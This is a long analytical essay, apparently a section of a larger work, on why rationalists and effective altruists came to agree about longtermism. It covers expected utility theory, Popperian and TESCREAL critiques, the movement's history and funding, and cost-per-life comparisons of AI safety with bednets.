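Yudkowsky corrects moral intuitions in favor of larger numbers. *Feeling Moral* asks readers to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Most people choose to save the 400. Yudkowsky thinks this is foolish, because the gamble saves 450 people on average (0.9 × 500). He then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do. Now most people take the gamble. He advises anyone whose feelings get in the way of the arithmetic to "shut up and multiply".

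Switching choices between the two descriptions is a mistake, since the outcomes are identical, but people could fix it by taking the certain 400 both times. That would be wrong only if the last hundred lives matter as much as the first hundred, which Yudkowsky assumes in a parenthesis: "Lives saved don't diminish in marginal utility". If someone gives each of the last hundred lives only 0.4 of the weight of the others, saving all 500 is worth 440. The 90% chance of saving them is then worth 0.9 × 440 = 396, so she should take the certain 400.

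That would be a callous way to treat the last hundred in most situations. But if the 500 are the only people left on Earth, the gamble carries a 10% chance of human extinction, and a longtermist, more than anyone, should refuse it.

Yudkowsky does give moral reasons for his assumption. In *One Life Against the World*, he imagines pulling one of two deaf children off a railroad track and then sipping a soda while the train approaches the other. He argues that one life is immensely valuable and that two are worth twice as much. A philanthropist with $10 million should therefore prefer a chance of curing a disease that kills 10,000 people to an equal chance of curing one that afflicts a hundred. He concludes that when lives are at stake "we have a duty to maximize, not satisfice" (to satisfice is to settle for what is good enough). According to *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries*, he also holds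 that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present.

A reader who accepts these premises is most of the way to longtermism, but she still has to decide how many lives to count. Holden Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving the 8 billion people alive today or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born. The second number is almost 80 million times the first, and multiplying carefully doesn't settle which one to use.

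Yudkowsky is also willing to accept some very strange results. He asks whether it would be worse for one person to be torn apart by sharks or for a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) to have hiccups. If hiccups are bad at all, he says, then some number of them must be as bad as the shark attack, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence". Readers who have practiced on examples like this are less likely to dismiss longtermism because it sounds absurd. They are also more vulnerable to puzzles such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomical reward.

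But the claim about incoherence is too strong. Suppose the first person's hiccups are bad by 1 unit, the second's by half a unit, the third's by a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds 2, however many people hiccup. If a shark attack is bad by 1,000 units, no number of hiccups will match it, and someone with these preferences can be consistent. It would be odd to care so much less about the tenth person's hiccups than the first's, but that is an objection to her values rather than her logic.

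### What the theorem proves

Rationalists who say that consistent people must maximize expected utility usually have in mind a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

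- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when everything else about the two gambles is the same.

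They proved that such a person acts as if she had given every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The numbers come from her preferences. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. This procedure doesn't measure happiness or how much good an outcome does. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given.

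Arguments about small probabilities rely mostly on the independence axiom. The EA Forum essay *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one life for certain with flipping a coin and saving five lives if it lands heads. Its author would flip the coin. Independence then requires the same preference when the choice is available only if an earlier coin lands heads, so the author must also prefer a quarter chance of saving five lives to a half chance of saving one.

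Suppose someone will flip the coin for five times as many lives, however many she has already secured. Starting from one life, her willingness to flip twenty times means she prefers a chance of about one in a million of saving 95 trillion people to saving one person for certain. Each step looked reasonable, yet the result is close to the choice that longtermists offer donors.

The weak point is the word "always". The theorem lets her stop wherever she likes, because it places no restriction on what she values.

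Suppose an egoist wants only to live as long as possible and expects another 40 years. If giving $100 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹², it adds about a thousandth of a second to her life on average. She can satisfy all four axioms and spend the money on dinner instead. She might vote for a government that takes extinction seriously because she doesn't want to die in a catastrophe, but she gives no weight to people in the year 5000.

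An altruist can stop too. Suppose her utility for saving n lives is

u(n) = n / (1 + n/10¹⁰)

She always prefers to save more people. The first life counts for 1, and for small numbers utility is almost exactly the number of lives, so she agrees with Yudkowsky about the 400 and the 500. But utility levels off and never reaches 10 billion. In the series of coin flips, she accepts the first fourteen and refuses the fifteenth, when she already has about six billion lives to lose. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, $100 has a 10⁻¹² chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives, which is worth

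10⁻¹² × 10¹⁰ = 0.01

to her, while the nets are worth 0.025. She buys the nets.

This depends on her counting the lives she saves herself. If her utility leveled off with the total number of people who ever live, saving one more child would add almost no utility when the future already contained trillions of people. The nets would lose nearly all their value, and she would again choose AI safety. So a limit on utility doesn't always favor the near future. The axioms permit either way of counting, so a person needs moral reasons to choose between them.

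### The values that rationalists bring

A longtermist can accept all of this and reply that actual rationalists aren't egoists. Surveys suggest that most lean toward consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and many already care about strangers. Better reasoning then magnifies their existing altruism.

On the same AI figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves the equivalent of 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as $100 spent on nets. A donor who gives each future life only one-thousandth of the weight of a present one should still choose AI safety, because her $100 would save the equivalent of 0.1 present lives there and 0.025 through nets. She would be indifferent if she gave each future life one four-thousandth of the weight. So unless she limits how much future lives can count in total, even a faint concern for future people can decide where her money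 goes.

There is also a reason to correct upward, as Yudkowsky does, when feelings about large and small groups conflict. Many people who do little for strangers wish they cared more, and hardly anyone wishes they cared less.

This account seems right for many individual rationalists, but it relies on much the same moral premise that effective altruists start from. Economics students also learn the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and few of them become longtermists as a result. Readers of the Sequences may differ because they got the decision theory together with an argument for saving as many lives as possible.

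### Which came first

Yudkowsky was working on AI well before he began the Sequences, his essays on rationality, in 2006. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). At first he wanted to create an AI smarter than people as soon as possible. He later decided that this would probably be disastrous unless its makers took great care over its goals, and he called an AI with the right goals "Friendly AI".

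He wrote them partly to help people think about this problem. According to *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a summary of part of the Sequences, people who hear about Friendly AI tend to propose a solution at once, typically an "amazingly simple utility function" for the AI to maximize. The summary connects this mistake with Yudkowsky's essays on evolution. Natural selection favors whatever leaves the most descendants, which is about as simple as a goal could be. Yet it produced people with many separate desires, including desires for music, friendship and fairness. An AI that pursued only one of these would leave out most of what people care about.

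Yudkowsky was already worried about AI, and he chose topics that would help others understand that worry. He also hoped that some readers would give money to his institute. His case would be some evidence that good reasoning leads to worry about AI if he had studied reasoning first and then, to his surprise, begun to worry. Readers who found these topics interesting also had more reason to stay than those who didn't.

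The reasoning may still be good. A doctor who learns statistics to prove that her drug works may learn it well enough to discover that the drug doesn't work. Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether building AI quickly was a good idea. But his subject was AI before and after, so we can't tell from his example where people would end up if they tried to reason better without a subject already in mind.

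### The Popperian objection

Some people who care just as much about good reasoning reject this route at its first step. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try hard to refute them. His followers see little use in assigning degrees of belief to the theories that survive, or in forecasting the distant future. One of them, Vaden Masrani, argued in 2020 that "Bayesian epistemology", the practice of reasoning with credences and expected values, had misled longtermists.

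Masrani's target was an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In one example, a donor thinks there is a 1% chance of a world government in the next century. She believes that $1 billion in grants would improve the average life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilization ends. With 10¹⁵ future lives, her $10,000 does as much good as saving

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 10¹⁵ × (10⁴/10⁹) = 100 lives

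The same $10,000 saves about three lives through malaria nets. Masrani objects that researchers carefully measured the malaria figure, while the earlier figure comes from invented numbers, so comparing the two makes no sense. Anyone who dislikes the answer can invent different numbers, and no evidence could prove them wrong.

He also argues that expected values over the whole future are undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures. He compares them to an endless row of black and white balls. If the colors alternate, half the balls seem to be black, but if we rearrange the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one, two-thirds seem to be. If the black balls are the futures in which humanity dies out, the "probability" of extinction depends on the order in which we list the futures.

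This is a good argument against finding probabilities by counting cases in an infinite list. But a Bayesian can instead give the first future on her list a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and reordering the list doesn't change them. However, if the values grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, the expected value has no finite total. For example, if the futures are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. So Masrani's conclusion can be true of some ways of valuing the future, though his example doesn't establish it for all of them.

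His point about knowledge is stronger. Following Popper, he argues that nobody can predict a history that depends on future discoveries, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Someone in 1200 couldn't have given the internet even a low probability, because she couldn't have conceived of it. She could still have wondered whether there would be people in 800 years, and a longtermist needs only broad questions like that. But whether $100 spent today makes extinction less likely may well depend on technologies nobody has yet imagined.

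Zach Freitas-Groff replied to Masrani in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*. He shares the worry about utopian thinking but considers the attack on expected value mistaken. Longtermists needn't claim to know the probabilities, because they can average over their uncertainty about them. If a donor thinks it equally likely that $100 lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹² and that it does nothing, she can use the average, 5 × 10⁻¹³. The expected value of the AI safety donation then falls from 100 lives to 50. According to Freitas-Groff, this kind of uncertainty would defeat longtermism only if the probabilities were much lower where the future was larger. For example, a future of 10²⁴ lives would add nothing to the case based on 10¹⁴ only if the chance of affecting it were ten billion times smaller.

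Freitas-Groff adds that rejecting expected utility may not get rid of longtermism. The best-known alternative for uncertain probabilities comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Their rule is to evaluate each option using the set of probabilities that is worst for it, among those one finds reasonable, and then pick the option that does best. Freitas-Groff thinks this would probably lead to a pessimistic longtermism, concerned above all with preventing suffering in the long run. That is plausible if the donor is unsure only how large the danger is. If she also takes seriously the possibility that safety work achieves nothing, she has to evaluate safety work on that assumption under this rule, and she is likely to buy nets instead.

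Such alternatives also have an awkward consequence. Someone who avoids an option because its odds are unclear may prefer not to learn the odds, in case they draw her toward it. Freitas-Groff takes this as a reason to stay with expected utility, which follows from what he calls a "really nice set of axioms" by the statistician Leonard Savage. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's axioms yield a person's credences as well as her utilities. But the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that Savage's full axioms also imply an upper limit on utility, so someone who obeys them can't value every extra life equally, however many there are. The axioms don't determine the limit, which may be too high to matter at 10¹⁴ lives.

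Masrani wants to help people as much as the longtermists do. He recommends the data-focused approach of MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, and Popper's advice to work against definite evils such as poverty and disease. He disagrees with a Bayesian donor about what counts as a good reason to expect a donation to help.

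## The view that shared ancestry and money explain the agreement

Masrani assumes that longtermists reasoned their way to their view, though he thinks they reasoned badly. Other critics doubt this and think effective altruists and rationalists agree about the far future because both took the idea from the same small group of people, who had held it since the 1990s, and because a few very rich donors then paid to spread it. On this view, the arguments about credences and bednets are mostly justifications for a belief that was already there.

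### The TESCREAL thesis

The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that seven related ideologies drive many companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI more capable than any existing system. They call the ideologies TESCREAL, after their initials. Globaia's digest of the paper lists the following people and dates.

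| Letters | Ideology | Main idea | People and dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 |
| E | Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, given free markets | Max More, from 1988 |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky |
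| C | Cosmism | Our descendants will merge with machines and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky's LessWrong, 2009 |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good | MacAskill and Ord |
| L | Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Greaves |

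Torres treats the first four as facets of transhumanism, according to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes four reasons Gebru and Torres give for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies have common roots and many of the same members. They promise either paradise or doom. Their leading figures share discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ that go back to the eugenics movement. Billionaires also support them. Gebru and Torres infer that these beliefs drive the race to build AGI, although they accept that many people working on AGI don't hold them.

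The link with eugenics is central to this view. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk also lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. This is a reason to look closely at what some of these people have believed about intelligence, but it does less to explain longtermism, since a person can worry about the next generation's IQ without thinking about the far future.

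The claim about common roots matters more here. Torres presented it to a general audience in Truthdig's 2023 article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders. In this account, transhumanists started rationalism because their plans would need many clever people. Effective altruism came, roughly, from rationalists turning to ethics. Longtermism followed in the early 2010s, when effective altruists noticed how many people could exist in the future. If this history is right, we should expect rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism to agree.

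### The transhumanists before LessWrong

The strongest evidence for shared ancestry comes from the years before 2009. The Extropians were the first organized transhumanists. Their magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and their e-mail list was very busy, according to Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute.

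Some of these people were already comparing charities in 2002, five years before GiveWell existed. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, cites material from that year, some of it by the Singularity Institute. The material presented transhumanist goals as the best use of charitable donations, measured by lives saved or improved per dollar. So a donor could have come across a cost-effectiveness argument for funding AI research over ordinary charity before either movement had taken shape.

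This fits the rationalists well, since their founder was an Extropian first, then an AI researcher, and only later wrote essays on how to think. It fits effective altruism less well. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. That same year Toby Ord, then a graduate student at Oxford, used a utilitarian forum called Felicifia to informally launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. LessWrong didn't open until 2009, so effective altruism can't simply be LessWrong's members turning to ethics, although people in the two movements soon met online.

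Ord himself is a more direct link. He writes in his book *The Precipice* that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met, in 2003. By 2007 Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Bostrom helped create the first logo of Giving What We Can.

### A public face and a core

Gleiberman argues that such links were typical. In her account, effective altruism had two versions from the beginning. Newcomers and journalists heard about global poverty, while the movement's leaders and most committed members cared mainly about existential risk and AI. Phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" were vague enough to cover both. Newcomers who had agreed to help people impartially, thinking of people in Malawi, would later learn that this also included people in the year 3000.

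She spent four years reading the movement's websites and forums without taking part. Out of more than 12,000 documents, she analyzed 4,836, including 849 items from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. She used web archives to recover deleted pages. She didn't interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

She found a candid exchange from 2011, in which a high-school student on Felicifia asked why the organisation that became 80,000 Hours talked only about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as Utilitymonster, replied that the organisation should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let committed members hear about existential risk, and send resources there if a good opportunity came up.

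Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people to what he called "the actual plot". In 2015 he wrote that existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face. Scott Alexander, a popular rationalist blogger, agreed that year that supporters of AI charities should keep fairly quiet about them in public. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, explained in 2018 that the group prioritized the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

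The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum and the movement's main conferences, also described its outreach as a funnel, in which many people enter at the top and a few reach the core. As expected, the 2017 survey of the movement found that newcomers were usually drawn to poverty relief and that many moved to other causes later.

These messages show that some influential people deliberately led with poverty, but not how many did. Gleiberman's method also makes the core look more united than it may have been. She gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and she holds that effective altruism is essentially what its founders and leaders say it is. By that definition, a donor who cares only about malaria counts as being on the edge of the movement, however long they have belonged to it. Gleiberman acknowledges that the leaders disagree, that some committed members still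 put poverty first, and that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good.

Her documents also contain evidence against this view. Utilitymonster guessed that only 10–15% of the general membership of Giving What We Can was heavily interested in existential risk in 2011. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists tend to begin with poverty or animals, then hear the arguments about existential risk, take them seriously and "often are convinced". Gleiberman reads this as a description of recruitment, but effective altruists would have described their experience in much the same way if effective giving really did lead people to care about the far future.

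The people who went through the funnel disagree about what happened to them. One wrote in 2022 that they took several years to accept longtermism but never felt tricked. A former employee of one organisation was disturbed to hear colleagues say, with a wink, that poverty was just what got people in the door. Gleiberman calls the process indoctrination, arguing that each claim follows from the one before and nobody checks the whole against reality. That is a fair warning about long arguments in general. However, any argument for a surprising conclusion starts from something the listener already believes, so we can't judge whether the steps are sound from their order.

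### Was longtermism a departure?

Other critics accept the history that Gleiberman rejects, and complain that effective altruism has strayed from its original focus on helping poor people. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which reviews a collection of essays critical of the movement, gives the familiar version of this history, in which the movement began with two charity evaluators focused on people now alive. Journalists have called longtermism a recent outgrowth or a breakaway sect, and often blame money from Silicon Valley. The EA Forum post *Buying Good* instead blames the definition of effective altruism for being so open that almost any cause can qualify as "effective".

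One account is that the founders were longtermists all along, so their views never shifted; another is that they changed their minds around 2015, which would mean their earlier support for bednets wasn't a cover for longtermism. To decide between these accounts, one would want to know what the founders wrote to one another before there was much money, when each first took existential risk seriously, and where they sent their own donations. Gleiberman's documents help with the dates.

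| Person | Early sign of interest in existential risk | Role in effective giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toby Ord | Discussed it with Bostrom from 2003 | Launched Giving What We Can in 2007 |
| Jason Matheny | Called reducing it the cheapest way to save lives, 2006 | Introduced Ord to measures of global health |
| Robert Wiblin | Blogged about it from 2009 | Ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2013–2015 |
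| Nick Beckstead | Was writing about it by 2010 | Co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 |
| William MacAskill | Listed it as a cause by 2010 | Relaunched Giving What We Can with Ord in 2009 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Made AI safety a funding priority by 2016 | Co-founded GiveWell in 2007 |

Most of the people in Ord's circle knew about existential risk before effective altruism had a name, so longtermism wasn't a later addition to their thinking. Beckstead presented himself to the press as a campaigner against poverty while writing a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future.

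MacAskill's case is less clear. In 2022 he wrote that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold", and that the arguments only gradually persuaded him. Gleiberman thinks this reinforces a misleading history, since MacAskill had been mentioning existential risk as a worthwhile cause for more than a decade. But MacAskill could have thought the cause worthwhile for years before he believed it was the most important one.

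Karnofsky seems to have moved the furthest. He started by recommending charities with proven results, and in 2021 he wrote that his belief that this century is exceptionally important was very far from where he had expected to end up. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose argument for helping distant strangers inspired much of the movement, moved in the opposite direction. His 2015 book on effective altruism covers Bostrom's argument in some depth but presents it as a topic for the movement's more philosophical members. Since 2019 he has expressed growing alarm about how seriously the movement takes the argument.

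So the critics who say the movement departed from its original focus are wrong about much of the Oxford leadership, but probably right about GiveWell and the many donors who had joined to fight malaria. The founders' private donations would be better evidence of their views than their forum posts, because a secret longtermist could easily talk about bednets but would be less likely to spend his own money on them instead of on what he thinks matters most.

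### What money can do

A donor can make a belief common among a movement's professionals without persuading anybody. Suppose 100 people hear the case for longtermism and 30 accept it. A funder then pays 20 of those 30 to work on the far future full-time, and other employers in the movement hire five of the remaining 70. Now 80% of the professionals are longtermists, though only 30% of the people who heard the case accepted it. Newcomers who look to the professionals for guidance will think that nearly everyone who considers the question carefully accepts longtermism.

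The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a project GiveWell began in 2011 to look for riskier opportunities than proven health programs, and by 2016 it had made AI safety a priority.

Some of Open Philanthropy's grants connect the two movements directly. The European Summer Program on Rationality teaches mathematically gifted teenagers and grew out of the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation. Gleiberman counts $340,000 in Open Philanthropy funding while the program belonged to the Center and $5,225,000 after it became independent. Open Philanthropy also offered university lecturers about $30,000 to $50,000 to create courses on effective altruism or longtermism. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year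 of getting involved, had gained work experience at Bostrom's institute, a place at the rationality program, a university scholarship from Open Philanthropy and a separate $50,000 fellowship. A teenager in that position has strong incentives to find longtermism convincing.

People already in the movement also had reasons to favor work on AI. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring the people it dealt with. According to Globaia, work on AI earned the highest scores, while work on poverty or climate change earned low ones.

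Still, the order of events counts against the idea that money was the original cause. Ord, Matheny and Beckstead were all interested in existential risk before Moskovitz's money reached GiveWell's project in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna also began by backing a charity evaluator known for bednets. Their advisers seem to have changed their minds, and the money followed. Grants can explain why the belief later spread so widely among professionals, but not why the first people held it.

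The critics' totals are also a poor measure of how much anyone has spent promoting longtermism, because they include both the backers of AI companies and people trying to slow those companies down. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, lists a cryptocurrency tycoon's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute as "TESCREAL" money. The Future of Life Institute campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Jaiswal reports the claim that billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and names Musk, Altman and Andreessen among them.

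Wealth from AI does create a more specific problem, because a donor whose fortune depends on AI has a financial reason to think it is the most important technology in history. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind, co-founded two institutes that study existential risk, and is a major donor to effective altruist organisations. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of existential risk lets AI companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do. *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, includes Anthropic with DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies whose race grew out of the movement. But a donor with money in AI has no obvious financial reason to think that it may kill everyone, or to pay for research and campaigns that could slow it down.

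A great deal of money has also gone to causes that longtermists supposedly used only to attract recruits. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the organisation he co-founded in 2009 had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for bednets, deworming medicine and similar work. According to Greaves and MacAskill, Open Philanthropy was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk in 2021. It has continued to fund global health and farm animal welfare under its new name. The work on poverty saved lives, and the amount spent on it makes it harder to believe that its only purpose was recruitment.

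### "ERL"

By September 2026 a well-informed journalist could treat the movements as a single thing. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published on the news site Talking Points Memo, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, combines effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism into "ERL" and calls the popular version a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. He had been following an alarm about AI safety that began with Twitter posts by the researcher Jacob Coxon. A newspaper profile reported that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist subculture.

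Marshall is more generous at first, and finds the basic idea of effective altruism almost impossible to disagree with. In his account, the trouble starts with the rationalists' preoccupation with extinction, often centuries or millions of years away, which MacAskill gave the name "longtermism". So Marshall, too, describes a departure, in which effective altruism began as a sensible approach to charity and then took on the rationalists' obsession.

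The abbreviation is convenient for a reader who wants to know why the same people keep turning up in stories about AI, but it treats the movements as one, which makes the agreement between them impossible to investigate. It also implies that rationalists in general are concerned with the very distant future, although many of them expect the danger from AI within their own lifetimes.

The prominence of ERL among people who fear AI gives Marshall pause, but he adds that even if ERL is absurd, it doesn't follow that AI is fine.

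### What ancestry leaves unexplained

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist community, has criticized the movement's public relations. Gleiberman quotes a 2017 post in which Brennan complains that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductory articles about global poverty. But in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether we can learn anything from the label about the beliefs it covers, which Brennan calls "loosely connected".

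One difficulty is that Torres defines a TESCREAList broadly, as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, reads *What We Owe the Future* and finds it convincing would be linked to both effective altruism and longtermism. She would therefore be a TESCREAList, even if she had never heard of the Extropians. Under this definition, every longtermist effective altruist counts as evidence that the communities overlap, whatever led them to longtermism.

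The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. The investor Marc Andreessen, who put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks developing AI is a moral obligation to our children. Yudkowsky thinks AGI built under anything like present conditions will kill everyone, and would accept military strikes on data centers to prevent it. Torres replies that both hope advanced technology will eventually take humanity to the stars. If so, that would explain why they both find AI so important, but not why Yudkowsky wants to stop its development and Andreessen wants to speed it up.

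So transhumanist ancestry isn't enough to make someone a longtermist effective altruist, and some parts of longtermism don't depend on it. Sidgwick rejected discounting future welfare in the nineteenth century, and a philosopher uninfluenced by transhumanism could combine his view with an estimate of how many people might live. The Extropians and their successors seem to have supplied the belief that AI and space settlement are real possibilities. The largest population estimates and most of the urgency come from that belief. Kessler, a researcher at the London School of Economics, similarly describes longtermism as a combination of Bostrom's philosophy, effective altruism and the way people talk in Silicon Valley.

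None of this history can show that longtermism is false, but it does affect how much the agreement should impress an outsider. Suppose a thoughtful movement accepts a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. An outsider who starts at 50% and learns that one movement has accepted longtermism should raise her credence to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

If a second movement has accepted it quite independently, she should go to

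0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 80%

If the second movement would have believed whatever the first one did, she should stay at 67%.

Ord's and Karnofsky's agreement is probably some evidence for the argument about existential risk, though weaker than if they had thought of it themselves. Ord heard about existential risk from Bostrom, but he was a trained philosopher who could have rejected the argument, and Singer considered much the same argument without making existential risk his priority. Karnofsky had years of practice at turning down charities whose evidence was weak.

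## The view that the two agree about extinction, not about the far future

Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everybody within twenty years has good reason to want to prevent it, even if she never thinks about the far future. Many effective altruists and rationalists talk about AI this way. If that is their real reason for concern, the two groups agree about a danger to people alive today, and there may be no shared longtermism to explain, whether by good arguments or by shared friends.

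### Death within a lifetime

Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger, put this case to effective altruists in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), shortly before MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. On that timeline, Alexander wrote, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". Yet effective altruists often began by asking people to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought this added a controversial premise to an argument that didn't need one. The same was true of pandemics and nuclear war, since the projects longtermists fund mostly aim to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

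Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely make different choices. To get them to disagree, he had to invent an unrealistic offer. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options do equal good for the people alive:

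1 billion × 0.1 = 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million lives

A short-termist could choose either to prevent the war or to end poverty for a billion people, while a longtermist would prevent the war. But nobody can be certain of ending poverty for that many people.

A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 present lives, which the best charities can save for about $30 million. A donor who counts only present lives should therefore pay up to $30 million to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. A longtermist should pay far more, so the two disagree only about projects that cost more than $30 million for that reduction. Alexander doubted that longtermists were proposing any, because $30 million could probably achieve a much larger reduction.

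He allowed for some exceptions. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01% a year for many centuries, or to improve people's values very gradually. In practice he rarely saw longtermists do either, because most of them expected AI to transform or end civilization within a century.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias came to a similar view after reading MacAskill's book. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring, he imagines a researcher on a bednet program who discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. She would need to convince people that the parasite exists, but she wouldn't need to convert them to effective altruism. Yglesias thinks the same is true of AI, because the dispute is over whether the danger is real. Effective altruists originally challenged people's values instead, since someone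 who gives money to an aquarium usually knows that the money would save more lives in Burundi.

Karnofsky's reasons fit this description. In his essay on "extra lives", he writes that he is convinced of the importance of AI risk mostly because he thinks it is very large and very neglected. He would still want people to work on it if it affected far fewer people than longtermists suppose, but he is less sure about working on very small risks. The size of the danger outweighs his doubts about how much to count people who might never exist.

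### The price of a present life

The forecaster Eli Lifland found all this suspiciously convenient. A donor who cares about future people as much as present ones should work on AI, and apparently so should a donor who doesn't care about them at all. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he estimated what it costs to save a present life in various ways. For AI, he took a 10% risk of catastrophe from Toby Ord and assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce it by a hundredth. That gives

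$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01) = $375 per life

| Use of the money | Cost per present life saved, or the equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's recommended health charities | $4,500 |

AI safety comes first even though this comparison gives future people no weight, which seems to prove Alexander right. Lifland disagreed because the figures are so rough that a tenfold or even hundredfold difference may mean little. His own estimate of the cost of saving a present life by preventing pandemics started at about $104,000, using Ord's 3% risk and the $250 billion estimate that Greaves and MacAskill also use. He then divided it by about a hundred, partly because the estimate was conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics.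 Without that adjustment, the health charities save a present life for less than a twentieth of the cost.

AI safety costs a twelfth as much per life saved as the health charities, but it could easily lose that advantage. In a reply to Lifland, a commenter who had covered the question in an 80,000 Hours newsletter guessed that money spent after the first billion dollars would do 10 to 100 times less good. AI safety would then cost between $3,750 and $37,500 per present life saved, and a neartermist could reasonably go back to buying bed nets. The increase would hardly matter to a longtermist, because if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, 12,500 times as many as are alive today, even the highest of those prices comes to $3 per life.

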